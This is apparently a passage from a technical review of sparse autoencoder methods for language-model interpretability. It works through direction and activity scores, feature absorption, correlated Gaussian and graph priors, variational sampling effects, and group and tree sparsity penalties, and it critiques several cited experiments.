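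Comparing directions avoids that problem, but even a random dictionary scores above zero, and its score is higher when there are fewer dimensions. Song and colleagues tested autoencoders on 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. TopK reached an MCC of 0.97 and a standard ReLU autoencoder reached 0.63. By a rough calculation, a random dictionary would score about 0.6 there, so the ReLU autoencoder may have recovered almost nothing. In the 100-dimensional test by Korznikov and colleagues, the best of 3,200 random latents would have a cosine of only about 0.35 with a given feature, so a random match is unlikely to pass a cutoff of 0.8.

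MCC also leaves out features that have no latent when the dictionary is smaller than the true set, because it averages only over matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues found the same weakness in the activity version, which gave a perfect score when the encoder kept only one of ten factors.

*SynthSAEBench* adds a uniqueness score, which is the number of distinct features among the latents' best matches divided by the number of latents. The score is low when many latents share the same best-matching features, but a high score on its own is weak evidence of recovery. With four times as many features as latents, random best matches would already give an expected uniqueness of about 0.88.

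### Activity scores

A latent can point in the right direction and still fire on the wrong inputs. To measure this, let A be the set of inputs that contain a feature and F the set on which its latent fires. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use the usual definitions:

precision = |A ∩ F| / |F|

recall = |A ∩ F| / |A|

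F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Low recall means that the latent misses inputs that contain the feature, and low precision means that it fires on inputs that don't.

A test needs both direction and activity scores because each can miss a fault that the other catches, as the absorbed dictionary {v₁, u} from the dog example shows. Its "dog" latent has exactly the right direction but a recall of 0.75, because it does not fire on golden retrievers. Its "golden retriever" latent fires on exactly the right inputs but has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true direction.

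F1 doesn't measure how strongly a latent fires, so shrinkage doesn't affect it, but it does depend on how common the feature is. A latent that fires on every input has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for a feature with firing rate p, which is 0.57 for a feature on 40% of inputs and 0.02 for one on 1%. An average F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the firing rates.

### Perfect reconstruction with poor recovery

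A toy dataset might have four features with perpendicular directions: the colours red and blue, and the shapes circle and square. Every input has one colour and one shape, each at strength 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The true dictionary has one latent per feature, while an alternative dictionary has one per combination, such as (red + circle)/√2 for a red circle.

An ordinary encoder can produce the combination codes. The red-circle latent adds the red and circle readings, subtracts 1, multiplies by √2 and applies ReLU. This gives √2 for a red circle and 0 for everything else. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, but their other scores differ:

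| Score | True dictionary | Combination dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average L1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Features with a cosine above 0.8 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.71 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |

The combination dictionary reconstructs just as well and has the better sparsity score, so it has the lower loss under a flat sparsity penalty, but it recovers no feature. Each of its latents is equally close to a colour and a shape, so its uniqueness could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, depending on how the program breaks ties. The estimated number of features doesn't separate the dictionaries either. Bereska and colleagues calculate it as the exponential of the entropy of the latents' shares of total activity, which is 4 for both.

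### When the data do not single out one set of features

It is debatable whether the combination dictionary is wrong. Adding any vector w to both colour directions and subtracting it from both shape directions leaves every combination unchanged. For example, red plus circle becomes (red + w) + (circle − w), which is the same activation. No amount of data is therefore enough to identify the experimenter's original colour and shape directions.

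This problem appeared in an informal experiment posted on a forum. The experiment used a trained toy model with two pairs of features and two hidden dimensions, and every input contained one feature from each pair. The model stored the two members of each pair in opposite directions, with one pair along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical. When an input's two features always had equal strength, L1 autoencoders mostly learned diagonal directions, which correspond to combinations of two features. Only one of the five runs shown found any of the true features. When the two strengths varied independently, the autoencoders learned the diagonals even more cleanly. A penalty on similar decoder directions did not help.

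The L1 penalty explains the preference for the diagonal directions. If the two strengths are a and b, the penalty is a + b for the true directions and √2 times the larger of a and b for the diagonal directions. When the strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, these penalties average 1 and 0.94, so the penalty is slightly lower for the diagonals. When the strengths are equal, it is 29% lower.

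Commenters objected that the autoencoder had not really failed, because it receives only h, and nothing in h identifies the axes the experimenter had in mind. One called learning four diagonal directions a success. Another pointed out that with equal strengths all the data lie on the diagonals, so the diagonals are the natural directions. The experimenter agreed about the equal-strength data and said its features were not the intended ones.

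## Correlated Gaussian priors: variational sparse autoencoders

A flat penalty corresponds to a prior with a separate factor for each latent, which treats the latents as independent. The simplest way to drop that assumption is to use a joint Gaussian, whose covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of latents. *From Organized Shelves to Layered Catalogs* (Li, Panteleev and colleagues, 2025), the fourth in a series of forum posts on structured priors, takes this approach. The first post in the series introduced the method, called the variational sparse autoencoder, and tested it on toy data. Its main claim was that a correlated prior recovers features far more cleanly than an uncorrelated one.

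### The variational loss

An ordinary encoder turns an activation h into a single code. A variational encoder turns it into a Gaussian distribution over codes, with a mean μᵢ and a variance sᵢ² for each latent:

q(z | h) = N(μ, S), where S is the diagonal matrix of the variances

The encoder computes μ and S from h, and the linear decoder receives a random draw z from q. Training minimises

E‖h − Dz‖² + β KL(q(z | h) ‖ N(0, Σ))

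Here E is the average over draws of z, and Σ is the prior's covariance matrix. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, and β sets how much this distance counts. For k latents it works out as

KL = ½ [μᵀΣ⁻¹μ + tr(Σ⁻¹S) − k + log(det Σ / det S)]

The first term penalizes the mean code and has the same role as the L1 sum in the ordinary loss. The logarithmic term stops the encoder from shrinking its variances to zero, because it grows without limit as they approach zero.

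If h is Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and β = 2σ², then the loss is, up to scale and a constant, an upper bound on −log p(h). Here p(h) is the model's probability density for the activation, averaged over all codes. The bound is exact when q equals the posterior distribution of z.

A Gaussian prior does not make codes sparse. For a single latent whose unit direction matches an activation of strength a, minimising (a − z)² + ½βz² gives z = a/(1 + β/2). This shrinks every latent value by the same factor, so z is zero only when a is zero, whereas an L1 penalty sets small values to zero. A variational sparse autoencoder therefore needs another source of sparsity, such as a TopK rule.

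### What a correlated Gaussian favours

Take two latents with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The prior's cost for a code is

½zᵀΣ⁻¹z = (z₁² + z₂² − 1.6z₁z₂) / 0.72

An isotropic prior, N(0, I), treats the latents as independent, and its cost is (z₁² + z₂²)/2.

| Code | Cost, isotropic prior | Cost, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.39 |

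The isotropic prior penalizes two active latents twice as much as one, while the correlated prior penalizes two less than half as much as one.

The last two rows are equal because a covariance is symmetric. The penalty is the same for a dog that is not a golden retriever as for a golden retriever that is not a dog, although the first is common and the second is impossible. Unequal variances can make the penalty larger when one latent is active alone than when the other is, but no covariance matrix can express the rule that a child implies its parent.

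A correlated prior discourages absorption in the dog example, where v₁ is the "dog" direction, v₂ is the "golden retriever" direction, and a quarter of dogs are golden retrievers. With Σ fixed at a correlation of 0.8, the average penalty is 1.18 for the true dictionary {v₁, v₂} and 1.74 for the absorbed dictionary {v₁, u}. Under the isotropic prior, the average penalty is 0.625 for both.

But the true dictionary doesn't have the lowest average penalty either. The unit directions 0.43v₁ + 0.90v₂ and 0.86v₁ − 0.51v₂ also reconstruct every activation exactly, with positive codes, and their average penalty is only 0.73. Both latents fire on every dog, so the latent closest to "golden retriever" has a precision of 0.25. The prior favors latents that fire together, so rotating the dictionary until they do can lower the penalty.

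### The toy study

The opening post tested the method on six kinds of toy data. For each kind, the researchers drew 10,000 sets of feature strengths from a Gaussian, multiplied them by the true directions and added noise. The variational encoder had a hidden layer of 64 ReLU units and produced a mean and a log-variance for each of 32 latents. Training used β = 1, the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 256 and 200 passes through the data. The baseline was an autoencoder with an L1 penalty.

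| True features | Error, L1 | Error, variational | Active latents of 32, L1 | Active latents of 32, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two perpendicular directions, variances 1 : 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 8 | 12 |
| 2. Two directions at 45°, equal variances | 0.020 | 0.014 | 8 | 12 |
| 3. Three features, correlations of 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 10 | 14 |
| 4. Three features, correlations of −0.8 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 10 | 13 |
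| 5. Correlated and anticorrelated groups | 0.028 | 0.020 | 11 | 14 |
| 6. A random covariance matrix | 0.032 | 0.025 | 12 | 15 |

The variational model's error is 22% to 33% lower, but it also has 25% to 50% more active latents, which usually reduces the error whatever the prior. The post describes the variational model's sparsity as comparable or higher, but the model is less sparse in every case by the post's own measure, the share of nonzero latents. A fair test would have matched the two models' L0.

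None of these numbers measures how well the models recovered the true features. The post doesn't report cosine similarity with the true directions, precision, or recall. The first two cases have only two features each, but the baseline used 8 latents and the variational model used 12, which is hard to reconcile with clean recovery.

The results do not report the two priors separately either, so no published number supports the post's central claim. The methods describe a comparison between an isotropic prior and one whose full covariance matrix is learned during training. The table has a single column for both, and the plot labels mention only the isotropic prior. The post still concludes that learning the covariance works better. Its summary instead attributes the improvement to a prior with a correlation of 0.8, but in the methods that figure describes the data in case 3.

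The data also have problems. The correlations in case 4 are impossible, because if three features each had variance 1 and every pair had a correlation of −0.8, their sum would have a variance of 3 − 4.8 = −1.8. The plots refer to anticorrelated pairs, so the data may have consisted of pairs instead. The layer sizes suggest that the activations had 32 dimensions, the same as the number of latents, so it is unclear whether any features were in superposition. Features with Gaussian strengths are also not sparse, because every feature is active on every input, half the time with a negative sign.

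### Why the likelihood cannot identify the features

The Gaussian data cause a deeper problem, and so does the Gaussian model. If z has distribution N(0, Σ) and h is Dz plus noise, then

h ~ N(0, DΣDᵀ + σ²I)

The dictionary and the covariance affect the likelihood only through the product DΣDᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing D with DA⁻¹ and Σ with AΣAᵀ leaves that product unchanged. Setting A = Σ^(−1/2) turns the prior into N(0, I). So every model with a correlated prior has the same likelihood as some model with an isotropic prior, and learning Σ cannot improve the fit unless something else restricts D.

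In the dog example, the codes of the true dictionary {v₁, v₂} have the second-moment matrix M from the hedging calculation:

[1, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25]

For the codes of the absorbed dictionary {v₁, u}, the matrix is

[0.75, 0; 0, 0.5]

Using each matrix as Σ gives the same DΣDᵀ, so the likelihood is the same for a correct dictionary with correlated latents as for a wrong dictionary with uncorrelated latents.

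The toy study's data have the same ambiguity as the earlier example of colours and shapes. In case 2, two independent features of variance 1 have directions 45° apart. Two perpendicular features with variances of 1.71 and 0.29 would produce exactly the same distribution of activations, so no method could tell from these data which pair the experimenter had chosen.

Training minimises a bound rather than the likelihood itself, and the diagonal encoder affects which solution it prefers. The exact posterior has the covariance matrix

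(Σ⁻¹ + DᵀD/σ²)⁻¹

A diagonal S can match this only if the matrix is diagonal. Otherwise the bound is loose and the loss is higher. With an isotropic prior, the matrix is diagonal when the columns of D are perpendicular, so the loss favours the principal axes of the data. In the dog example, one of these axes is 0.957v₁ + 0.290v₂, the same mixed direction that a single hedging latent learned.

A learned covariance removes even this preference for perpendicular columns, because its off-diagonal entries can cancel those of DᵀD. The latents of any best solution can be rescaled so that each has a posterior variance of 1, then rotated by any amount without changing the loss, since the posterior stays diagonal and DΣDᵀ stays the same. The learned prior therefore leaves the directions less determined than the isotropic one does.

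Fixing Σ at its true value would still not determine the directions, because many matrices A satisfy AΣAᵀ = Σ. Determining them requires a sparsity rule or some other departure from the Gaussian.

### From measured similarity to a graph

The second post of the series looked for a structure that could replace the freely learned covariance. It compared embedding vectors for five family relations: parent, sibling, spouse, uncle and grandparent. The average cosine similarity was about 0.72 within a category of relations and 0.18 between categories. The similarity matrix therefore looks block-diagonal, with high values in blocks along the diagonal and low values elsewhere. The researchers also predicted the "uncle" vector from "parent" and "sibling" with an error of at most about 1, compared with at least about 7 for a random target.

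Five relations give only ten pairs, so there is little evidence for the blocks. The embeddings were also synthetic, although Li and colleagues later described the result as block structure in language-model activations.

Another problem is that cosine similarity compares directions, while the prior's Σ describes which latents are active together. Two features can have similar directions and still exclude each other, as "parent" and "sibling" usually do for a given pair of people. A prior that gives them a positive correlation because their directions are similar would then be wrong.

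Li and colleagues encode such structure in a graph. Each pair of latents has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is large if the two are related and zero if they are not. The graph's Laplacian L is a matrix with the total weight of each latent's links on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ elsewhere. It gives a penalty on differences between linked latents:

zᵀLz = Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)², summed over pairs with i < j

The corresponding Gaussian prior has Σ⁻¹ proportional to L + εI. The small constant ε is needed because L assigns no penalty to codes in which all linked latents are equal, however large they are, so the integral of exp(−½zᵀLz) is infinite. For two latents with a link of weight 1, the correlation is 1/(1 + ε). Setting ε to 0.25 gives a correlation of 0.8 and the same penalties as before, up to a constant factor.

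The graph penalty is often easier to train with than the full variational loss. If the encoder's variances are fixed and z is set to the mean μ, the only part of the KL divergence that depends on the code is ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. With Σ⁻¹ proportional to L, this is the graph penalty, which Li and colleagues call the deterministic limit of the variational loss. The penalty needs only a list of links instead of a matrix with an entry for every pair of latents.

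The penalty pulls linked latents towards equal strength, which suits features that rise and fall together, but a parent and child don't. With a link of weight 1, the penalty is 1 for an ordinary dog's strengths of (1, 0) and 0 for strengths of (0.5, 0.5). Ordinary graph weights are also nonnegative, so the penalty cannot represent mutual exclusion.

In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues use a graph that links language model neurons that are active together. Training smooths each decoder direction over this graph, so the prior applies to each latent's direction rather than to which latents fire together. The paper reports better selective refusal when steering a model with these directions, but this does not measure whether the autoencoder recovers known features.

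### The GPT-2 crosscoder test

Li and colleagues tested the graph penalty on a crosscoder, which here encodes the activations of one layer and reconstructs those of the next. They trained three versions on activations from GPT-2 run on a collection of simple stories. The first used an L1 penalty, the second used a KL term with an isotropic Gaussian prior, and the third used the graph penalty without L1.

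| Version | Variance explained (R²) | Average share of inputs on which a latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.940 | 7.2% |
| Graph penalty | 0.935 | 15.3% |
| Isotropic Gaussian | 0.687 | 86.8% |

They report that 84.7% of the graph version's latents were dead, meaning that they never fired, and conclude that a structured penalty can replace L1 as a source of sparsity. But in each row of their results, the dead percentage almost exactly equals 100% minus the average firing rate, so it appears to measure how often latents are silent, not how many never fire. If so, the L1 version used half as many latents per input as the graph version and still reconstructed slightly better.

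They also checked whether the codes preserved neighbourhoods, using a graph of similar sentences as the reference. Precision among the 64 nearest neighbours was 0.0134 with the graph penalty and 0.0129 with L1, which is less than one correct neighbour out of 64 for either version. At 128 neighbours the two were nearly equal, and at 256 L1 was ahead, 0.0547 to 0.0528. L1 was also slightly ahead at all three sizes on NDCG, a score that gives more credit to correct neighbours ranked near the top. Li and colleagues suggest that one-way links in the sentence graph caused this. They don't report variation between training runs, so these differences could be noise.

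This experiment may not have tested a prior over latents. The formula penalises differences between latents, but the graph came from sentence embeddings. If the penalty actually gave similar sentences similar codes, it dropped the assumption that inputs are independent but kept the assumption that latents are independent.

The poor result for the isotropic version is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the prior and expect a KL term with a graph-based covariance to do at least as well as the graph penalty, but they did not test this. If the isotropic version sampled its latents, the random sampling could instead have caused the poor result.

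### What sampling does to selection

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the sampling step directly. They trained autoencoders on the 512-dimensional activations of a one-layer language model. The autoencoders combined a variational encoder with a TopK rule and had 2,048 latents, K = 256, and an N(0, I) prior. Most comparisons used 13 training runs per setting to distinguish real differences from random variation.

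With each variance fixed at 1, the KL divergence reduces to

KL = ½‖μ‖²

The released code doesn't sample in this setting, although an earlier write-up of the project described it as sampling. Without sampling, the variational autoencoder is just a TopK autoencoder with a penalty on the squared latents (an L2 penalty).

The two should therefore have given the same results, but at first they did not. Baker and Li traced the difference to five implementation details: a gradual increase in the penalty at the start of training, the form of the bias, the initial scale of the decoder weights, their initial distribution, and an adjustment to the decoder's gradient. When all five matched, the difference in explained variance was 0.0003, too small to distinguish from chance. Each detail on its own produced a difference many times larger than the variation between runs. A comparison of two priors in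 separately written programs could easily measure the effect of such details instead of the effect of the priors.

The L2 penalty lowered the explained variance from 0.900 for plain TopK to 0.846, but it also spread activity more evenly across latents. With plain TopK, 75% of latents were selected less than a tenth as often as they would be under equal use, while the penalised version had almost no such latents. Baker and Li had hoped that a variational encoder would favour general features, but they found no pressure towards them. The L2 penalty is proportional to c² when one latent carries a component of strength c, but to 2(c/2)² = c²/2 when two latents with the same direction share it equally, so it favours duplicate latents.

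When the encoder learned its variances and sampled, the explained variance fell to 0.329 at the smallest nonzero KL weight tried, 0.0001, and to zero at 0.01. Removing the KL term raised it only to 0.351. The prior thus accounted for about 4% of the drop relative to plain TopK, and sampling for the rest.

The cause is that the encoder adds noise to all 2,048 latents before the TopK rule selects 256 of them. In a trained autoencoder without noise, the 256th and 257th largest values typically differ by about 0.0001. The smallest noise the code permits has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so it changes which latents are selected.

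Baker and Li passed the same activations through a trained autoencoder twice, with different noise each time. The two sets of selected latents had a Jaccard similarity (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) of 0.109. They shared roughly 50 latents out of 256, where random selections would share 32. Almost a quarter of the selected latents had a mean of exactly zero and were selected only because of noise.

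Reducing the noise helped, but not enough. At the lowest noise level, TopK explained 0.749 of the variance and the similarity between selections rose to 0.292. BatchTopK followed the same pattern. JumpReLU selected latents more consistently at most noise levels, but strong noise disrupted its control of L0, which fell as low as 122 against a target of 256. Its explained variance stayed below 0.79, compared with 0.921 without noise.

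These results come from one small model, one layer and one dictionary size, and they do not measure recovery or test the correlated prior. Some of the findings probably still apply to a correlated prior. Noise comes before selection whatever Σ is, and removing the prior barely helped, so a correlated prior is unlikely to repair the selection.

Without sampling, a fixed correlated prior would add the penalty ½μᵀΣ⁻¹μ to a TopK autoencoder's loss, which might give duplicate latents an even larger advantage. With a correlation of 0.8, the penalty for a component of strength c is 1.39c² in one latent but only 0.14c² when two latents with the same direction share it. Sharing reduces the penalty by a factor of 10, compared with 2 under the isotropic prior. An experiment on toy data with known features could check whether such duplicates appear, but the series did not include one.

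### Sparse codes from a variational encoder

A variational encoder can produce sparse codes if it has another way to switch latents off. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from how an ordinary variational autoencoder treats a latent it does not need. The encoder gives that latent a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which matches the prior and reduces its KL term to zero. The decoder then receives only noise from the latent, so it gives the latent zero weight to keep the noise out of the reconstruction. But the decoder uses the same weights for every input, so a latent that is off for some inputs tends to be off for all of them, and the code uses the same few latents throughout.

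Their method, VAEase, multiplies each sampled latent by a gate before the decoder receives it:

z̃ᵢ = (1 − sᵢ)zᵢ

When a latent is unnecessary, sᵢ is close to 1 and the gate removes its noise. When it carries information, sᵢ is close to 0 and the gate passes its value through almost unchanged. The decoder weight can stay nonzero, so the same latent can be on for one input and off for another.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 500,000 artificial points, each from one of three four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. They counted how many latents carried information about each subspace; the correct number was 4. They also trained the methods on 512-dimensional activations from a small Pythia language model.

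| Method | Active latents on the three subspaces | Reconstruction error, Pythia | Average active latents, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary variational | 13, 13, 13 | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 39.5 | 22.5 |

The ordinary variational autoencoder used 13 latents in every subspace, close to the three subspaces' combined 12 dimensions, as expected from the argument about decoder weights. TopK scored poorly even though K was 4, because it used different sets of latents for different points in the same subspace. On a harder set of four curved surfaces with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, VAEase found 5, 5, 11 and 11, while the other methods found between 10 and 39.

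Lu and colleagues also prove that, as the decoder's noise goes to zero, the best VAEase solution uses exactly as many latents on each surface as the surface has dimensions. The result requires at least as many latents as the sum of the surfaces' dimensions.

Neither the theorem nor the experiments show that the latents match individual features. Any four independent directions within a four-dimensional subspace can reconstruct its points, so a method can find the right number of latents even if those latents mix features. VAEase also keeps the N(0, I) prior, so it found which latents belong together on each subspace without assuming any correlations. Its advantage came from the gate, not the prior. The gate has no hard cutoff like TopK's, which may be why sampling did not hurt VAEase in the way Baker and Li observed.

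Baker and Li suggest two remedies for their own method. The noise could enter the decision about which latents to select, with a separate path for their strengths, or the prior could put some probability exactly at zero. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) describes a prior of this second kind, called spike-and-slab, from an earlier method for variational sparse coding:

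p(z) = ∏ᵢ [αN(zᵢ; 0, 1) + (1 − α)δ(zᵢ)]

Each latent is active with probability α and otherwise exactly zero, as represented by the point mass δ. MAP inference cannot use such a prior, but a variational method can because it can compare probabilities instead of densities.

This prior is still a product over latents, so it is as unstructured as L1. Adding structure would mean replacing the independent on/off choices with a joint distribution. Unlike a covariance matrix, that distribution could give zero probability to "golden retriever" without "dog" while still allowing "dog" without "golden retriever".

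## Group and tree penalties

A penalty on sets of latents, instead of single ones, can express some dependence between latents without a full joint distribution. Statisticians and signal-processing researchers developed such penalties well before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. The simplest kind switches latents on and off in blocks, and a refinement arranges the blocks in a tree.

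### Selecting whole blocks

Divide the latents into groups, and write z_g for the part of the code that belongs to group g. The group penalty, which statisticians call the group lasso, is

R(z) = Σ ω_g ‖z_g‖, summed over groups

where ‖z_g‖ is the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and ω_g is a positive weight. If every group contains one latent, this is a weighted L1 penalty.

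The effect is easiest to see when the dictionary directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Let u be the list of readings along them and set all weights to 1. The best code minimises ½‖u − z‖² + λR(z), and each group can be solved separately. For any given length of z_g, the error is smallest when z_g points the same way as u_g, so only the length is left to choose:

z_g = max(0, 1 − λ/‖u_g‖) · u_g

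The factor of ½ makes the threshold λ instead of λ/2. The step either shrinks all the readings in a group by the same factor or sets them all to zero. At a threshold of 1, readings of (3, 4) have norm 5, so the step multiplies them by 0.8 and gives (2.4, 3.2). Readings of (0.3, 0.4) have norm 0.5, so both become zero. An L1 penalty would turn readings of (3, 0.4) into (2, 0), but the group penalty gives about (2.01, 0.27) because the large reading keeps the group's norm above the threshold.

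The penalty corresponds to a prior proportional to the product of exp(−ν‖z_g‖) over groups, so the groups are independent. One can sample from this prior by drawing a variance s for each group from a gamma distribution with shape (m + 1)/2 and rate ν²/2, where m is the size of the group, and then drawing each member independently from N(0, s). Because members of a group share s, their magnitudes tend to be large or small together. Their signed values are uncorrelated, so a covariance matrix does not show this dependence. For a group of two, the correlation between the absolute values is about 0.21.

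Putting "dog" and "golden retriever" in one group removes the direct incentive for absorption. A golden retriever's codes in the true and absorbed dictionaries, (1, 1) and (0, √2), both have norm √2, so both dictionaries have an average penalty of 1.10 over dogs. The true dictionary still doesn't minimize the penalty, because tilting the "golden retriever" direction about 27° towards the "dog" direction lowers the average to 1.06 while keeping reconstruction exact.

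### A tree of groups

The group penalty treats parent and child alike, although the parent can occur without the child but not the reverse. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues, 2010) accounts for this difference by arranging the latents in a tree fixed in advance and penalizing groups that each contain one latent and all its descendants. Setting a parent's group to zero therefore sets all its descendants to zero, while setting a child's group to zero can leave the parent nonzero.

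In the dog example, the groups are {dog, golden retriever} and {golden retriever}. With equal weights, the average penalty is 1.35 for the true dictionary and 1.46 for the absorbed one, so the tree penalty favors the true dictionary, whereas flat sparsity favored the absorbed one. It still favors some tilt towards the parent. If only the child's direction can move, the penalty is lowest, at 1.33, when that direction tilts about 17° towards the parent's. The "dog" latent then fires at 0.69 on golden retrievers instead of 1.

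The groups now overlap, so it is no longer possible to solve them separately. Jenatton and colleagues proved that a single pass gives the exact answer if it applies the shrinkage step to the smallest groups first and works up to the root. Take a tree with "dog" at the root and two children, with a threshold of 1 for every group:

| Step | "dog" | "golden retriever" | "poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
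| After each child's own group | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| After the root's group | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0 |

With readings of (0.3, 1.4, 0.5), the penalty on its own group shrinks "golden retriever" to 0.4. The root's group is then (0.3, 0.4, 0), whose norm is below 1, so all three latents become zero. Smaller groups are processed first because the larger groups then only rescale the remaining values, which doesn't disturb the smaller groups' solutions. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of latents, about the same as for L1.

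Real dictionaries do not have perpendicular directions, so the solver must alternate this shrinkage step with steps that reduce the reconstruction error. Also, if a feature has two parents, the groups no longer form a tree. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) describes the shrinkage step as harder for such overlapping groups, but still efficient if the penalty uses each group's largest entry instead of its Euclidean norm.

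Jenatton and colleagues point out that nonnegative codes can violate the tree rule, which is another problem for using the tree in a sparse autoencoder. For example, if the readings are (−0.5, 5, 0.5), a nonnegativity constraint first replaces −0.5 with zero, and the pass then gives (0, 3, 0). This leaves "golden retriever" on and "dog" off, the same pattern as in absorption.

The experiments measured reconstruction and classification, not recovery of known features. One test removed added noise from 12 standard images using wavelets, which are fixed image patterns at several scales with a natural tree order. At a medium noise level, the tree penalty beat L1 by about 1.1 decibels, or roughly a fifth less squared error.

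Tree-structured dictionaries learned from 50,000 small image patches filled in missing pixels more accurately than flat dictionaries of the same size. They reduced the error by about 4% when half the pixels were missing and by 9% when 90% were. Coarse patterns often appeared near the root and fine ones near the leaves. On 1,714 papers from a machine-learning conference, a tree of 13 topics had common words at the root and subfields below. But the tree and flat penalties did about equally well at telling two newsgroups apart.

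Jenatton and colleagues argue that learned dictionary elements will come to match whatever tree the penalty imposes. This helps optimisation, but it also makes a tidy learned tree weak evidence that the data had a tree structure.

### From a solver to an encoder

Sparse coding runs the shrinkage step many times for every input, whereas a sparse autoencoder encodes the input in one pass. If the group penalty is only a term in the autoencoder's loss, the ReLU still turns each latent on or off separately, so training can push the weights towards block patterns but can't guarantee them.

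Newer methods therefore put the group rule in the encoder. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers for vision models. These autoencoders use small blocks of latents as their basic units. Two variants apply TopK to blocks, keeping those with the largest norms and setting the rest to zero. Another learns a threshold for each block and applies block shrinkage.

The groups are also unknown before training. The usual solution is to fix them arbitrarily, for example by making every six consecutive latents a group, and let the contents of each group emerge during training. Because latents start out interchangeable, a fixed partition assumes only the number and size of the groups, not which concepts belong together. A method can relax the assumption about size by learning how many directions each group uses. It can also derive the groups from data. Jenatton and colleagues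 did this in a speed test on gene activity, building the tree by clustering the genes. The equivalent for autoencoders is to train an ordinary one and then group latents that fire together.

### Five groups with decaying penalties

Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, a paper from an ICLR 2025 workshop, fixed the groups and varied how heavily each is penalised. Their exponentially weighted group autoencoder has five groups, with penalty weights

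λₖ = λ_base × 0.5ᵏ

so the heaviest penalty is 16 times the lightest. They argue that uniform penalties encourage specific features to absorb general ones, and that unequal penalties leave room for both. They report less absorption than current sparse autoencoders, with state-of-the-art reconstruction and sparse probing scores (classification from a few latents).

The dog example shows roughly how much such weights could help if the penalty within each group is an L1 sum and the parent is in the more lightly penalised group. The best angle for the child's direction to tilt towards the parent's then has a sine equal to the parent's weight divided by the child's. If the two latents are in adjacent groups, this ratio is 0.5, so the tilt is 30° and the "dog" latent fires at only 0.42 on golden retrievers. If they are two groups apart, the tilt is about 14° and the latent fires at 0.74. If they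 are in the same group, absorption is complete. The parent is not guaranteed to end up in the lighter group, although general features fire more often, so penalising them lightly reduces the total penalty more.

Li and Ren also report negative correlations between groups, which they take to confirm a hierarchy. If these are correlations between the groups' activity, the inference is doubtful, because parent and child features should be positively correlated. A negative correlation between their latents could be a sign of absorption.

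### Blocks for features with several dimensions

Most recent work on blocks starts from a different problem, which is that some properties seem to need more than one direction. The months of the year, for instance, form a ring in some language models, and a ring needs at least two dimensions. According to Goodfire, an interpretability company, the directions that span such a property should fire together, so the sparsity rule should count blocks. In this work, a "feature" is a small subspace, and the members of a group are its coordinates.

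Flat sparsity handles multidimensional features badly. If only one latent may fire, reconstructing every point on a circle of radius 1 to within 0.1 takes 16 directions, or 32 if latents cannot be negative. A block of two perpendicular latents reconstructs them all exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general bound of this kind. It also shows that adding a diagonal direction lowers the L1 loss even when the dictionary already contains a perfect set of axes for the feature. Penalizing the block's Euclidean norm removes that incentive because the norm is the same for any perpendicular axes within the block, which also means the penalty cannot be used to identify the right axes.

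The SASA method keeps the s groups with the largest norms and lets the latents within them take either sign. An extra penalty reduces the number of directions each group uses.

Ground-truth tests of grouped autoencoders are scarce. The two main ones date from 2026, and neither includes parent and child features, so they don't test how the tree penalty affects absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi planted 256 features of 1 to 16 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space, with four active at a time. For each 16-dimensional feature, a TopK autoencoder spread most of its reconstruction over about 32 latents at an L0 of 64. At an L0 of 32, that number rose to 647, and the variance explained within the feature's subspace fell to 47%. SASA used 1.2 groups of width 16 and explained 96% of this variance at an L0 of 64, and used 2.1 groups of width 8 and explained 83% at an L0 of 32.

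This is strong evidence that blocks help with large features, but TopK was better for one-dimensional features, explaining 99.6% of the variance against 91.6% for SASA at the lower L0. The group count also does not account for what else a group contains, so a group of 16 directions passes the test for a one-dimensional feature even if its other 15 directions belong to something unrelated.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran the other test. Their data had 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles and helices, with four active per input. The block autoencoder had 256 blocks of three latents and kept four blocks, which suited the data about as well as possible. To score recovery, they found the block whose firing best tracked each feature and measured how much of the feature's contribution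 it rebuilt (R²):

| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Same, latents grouped afterwards (ValuePCA) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
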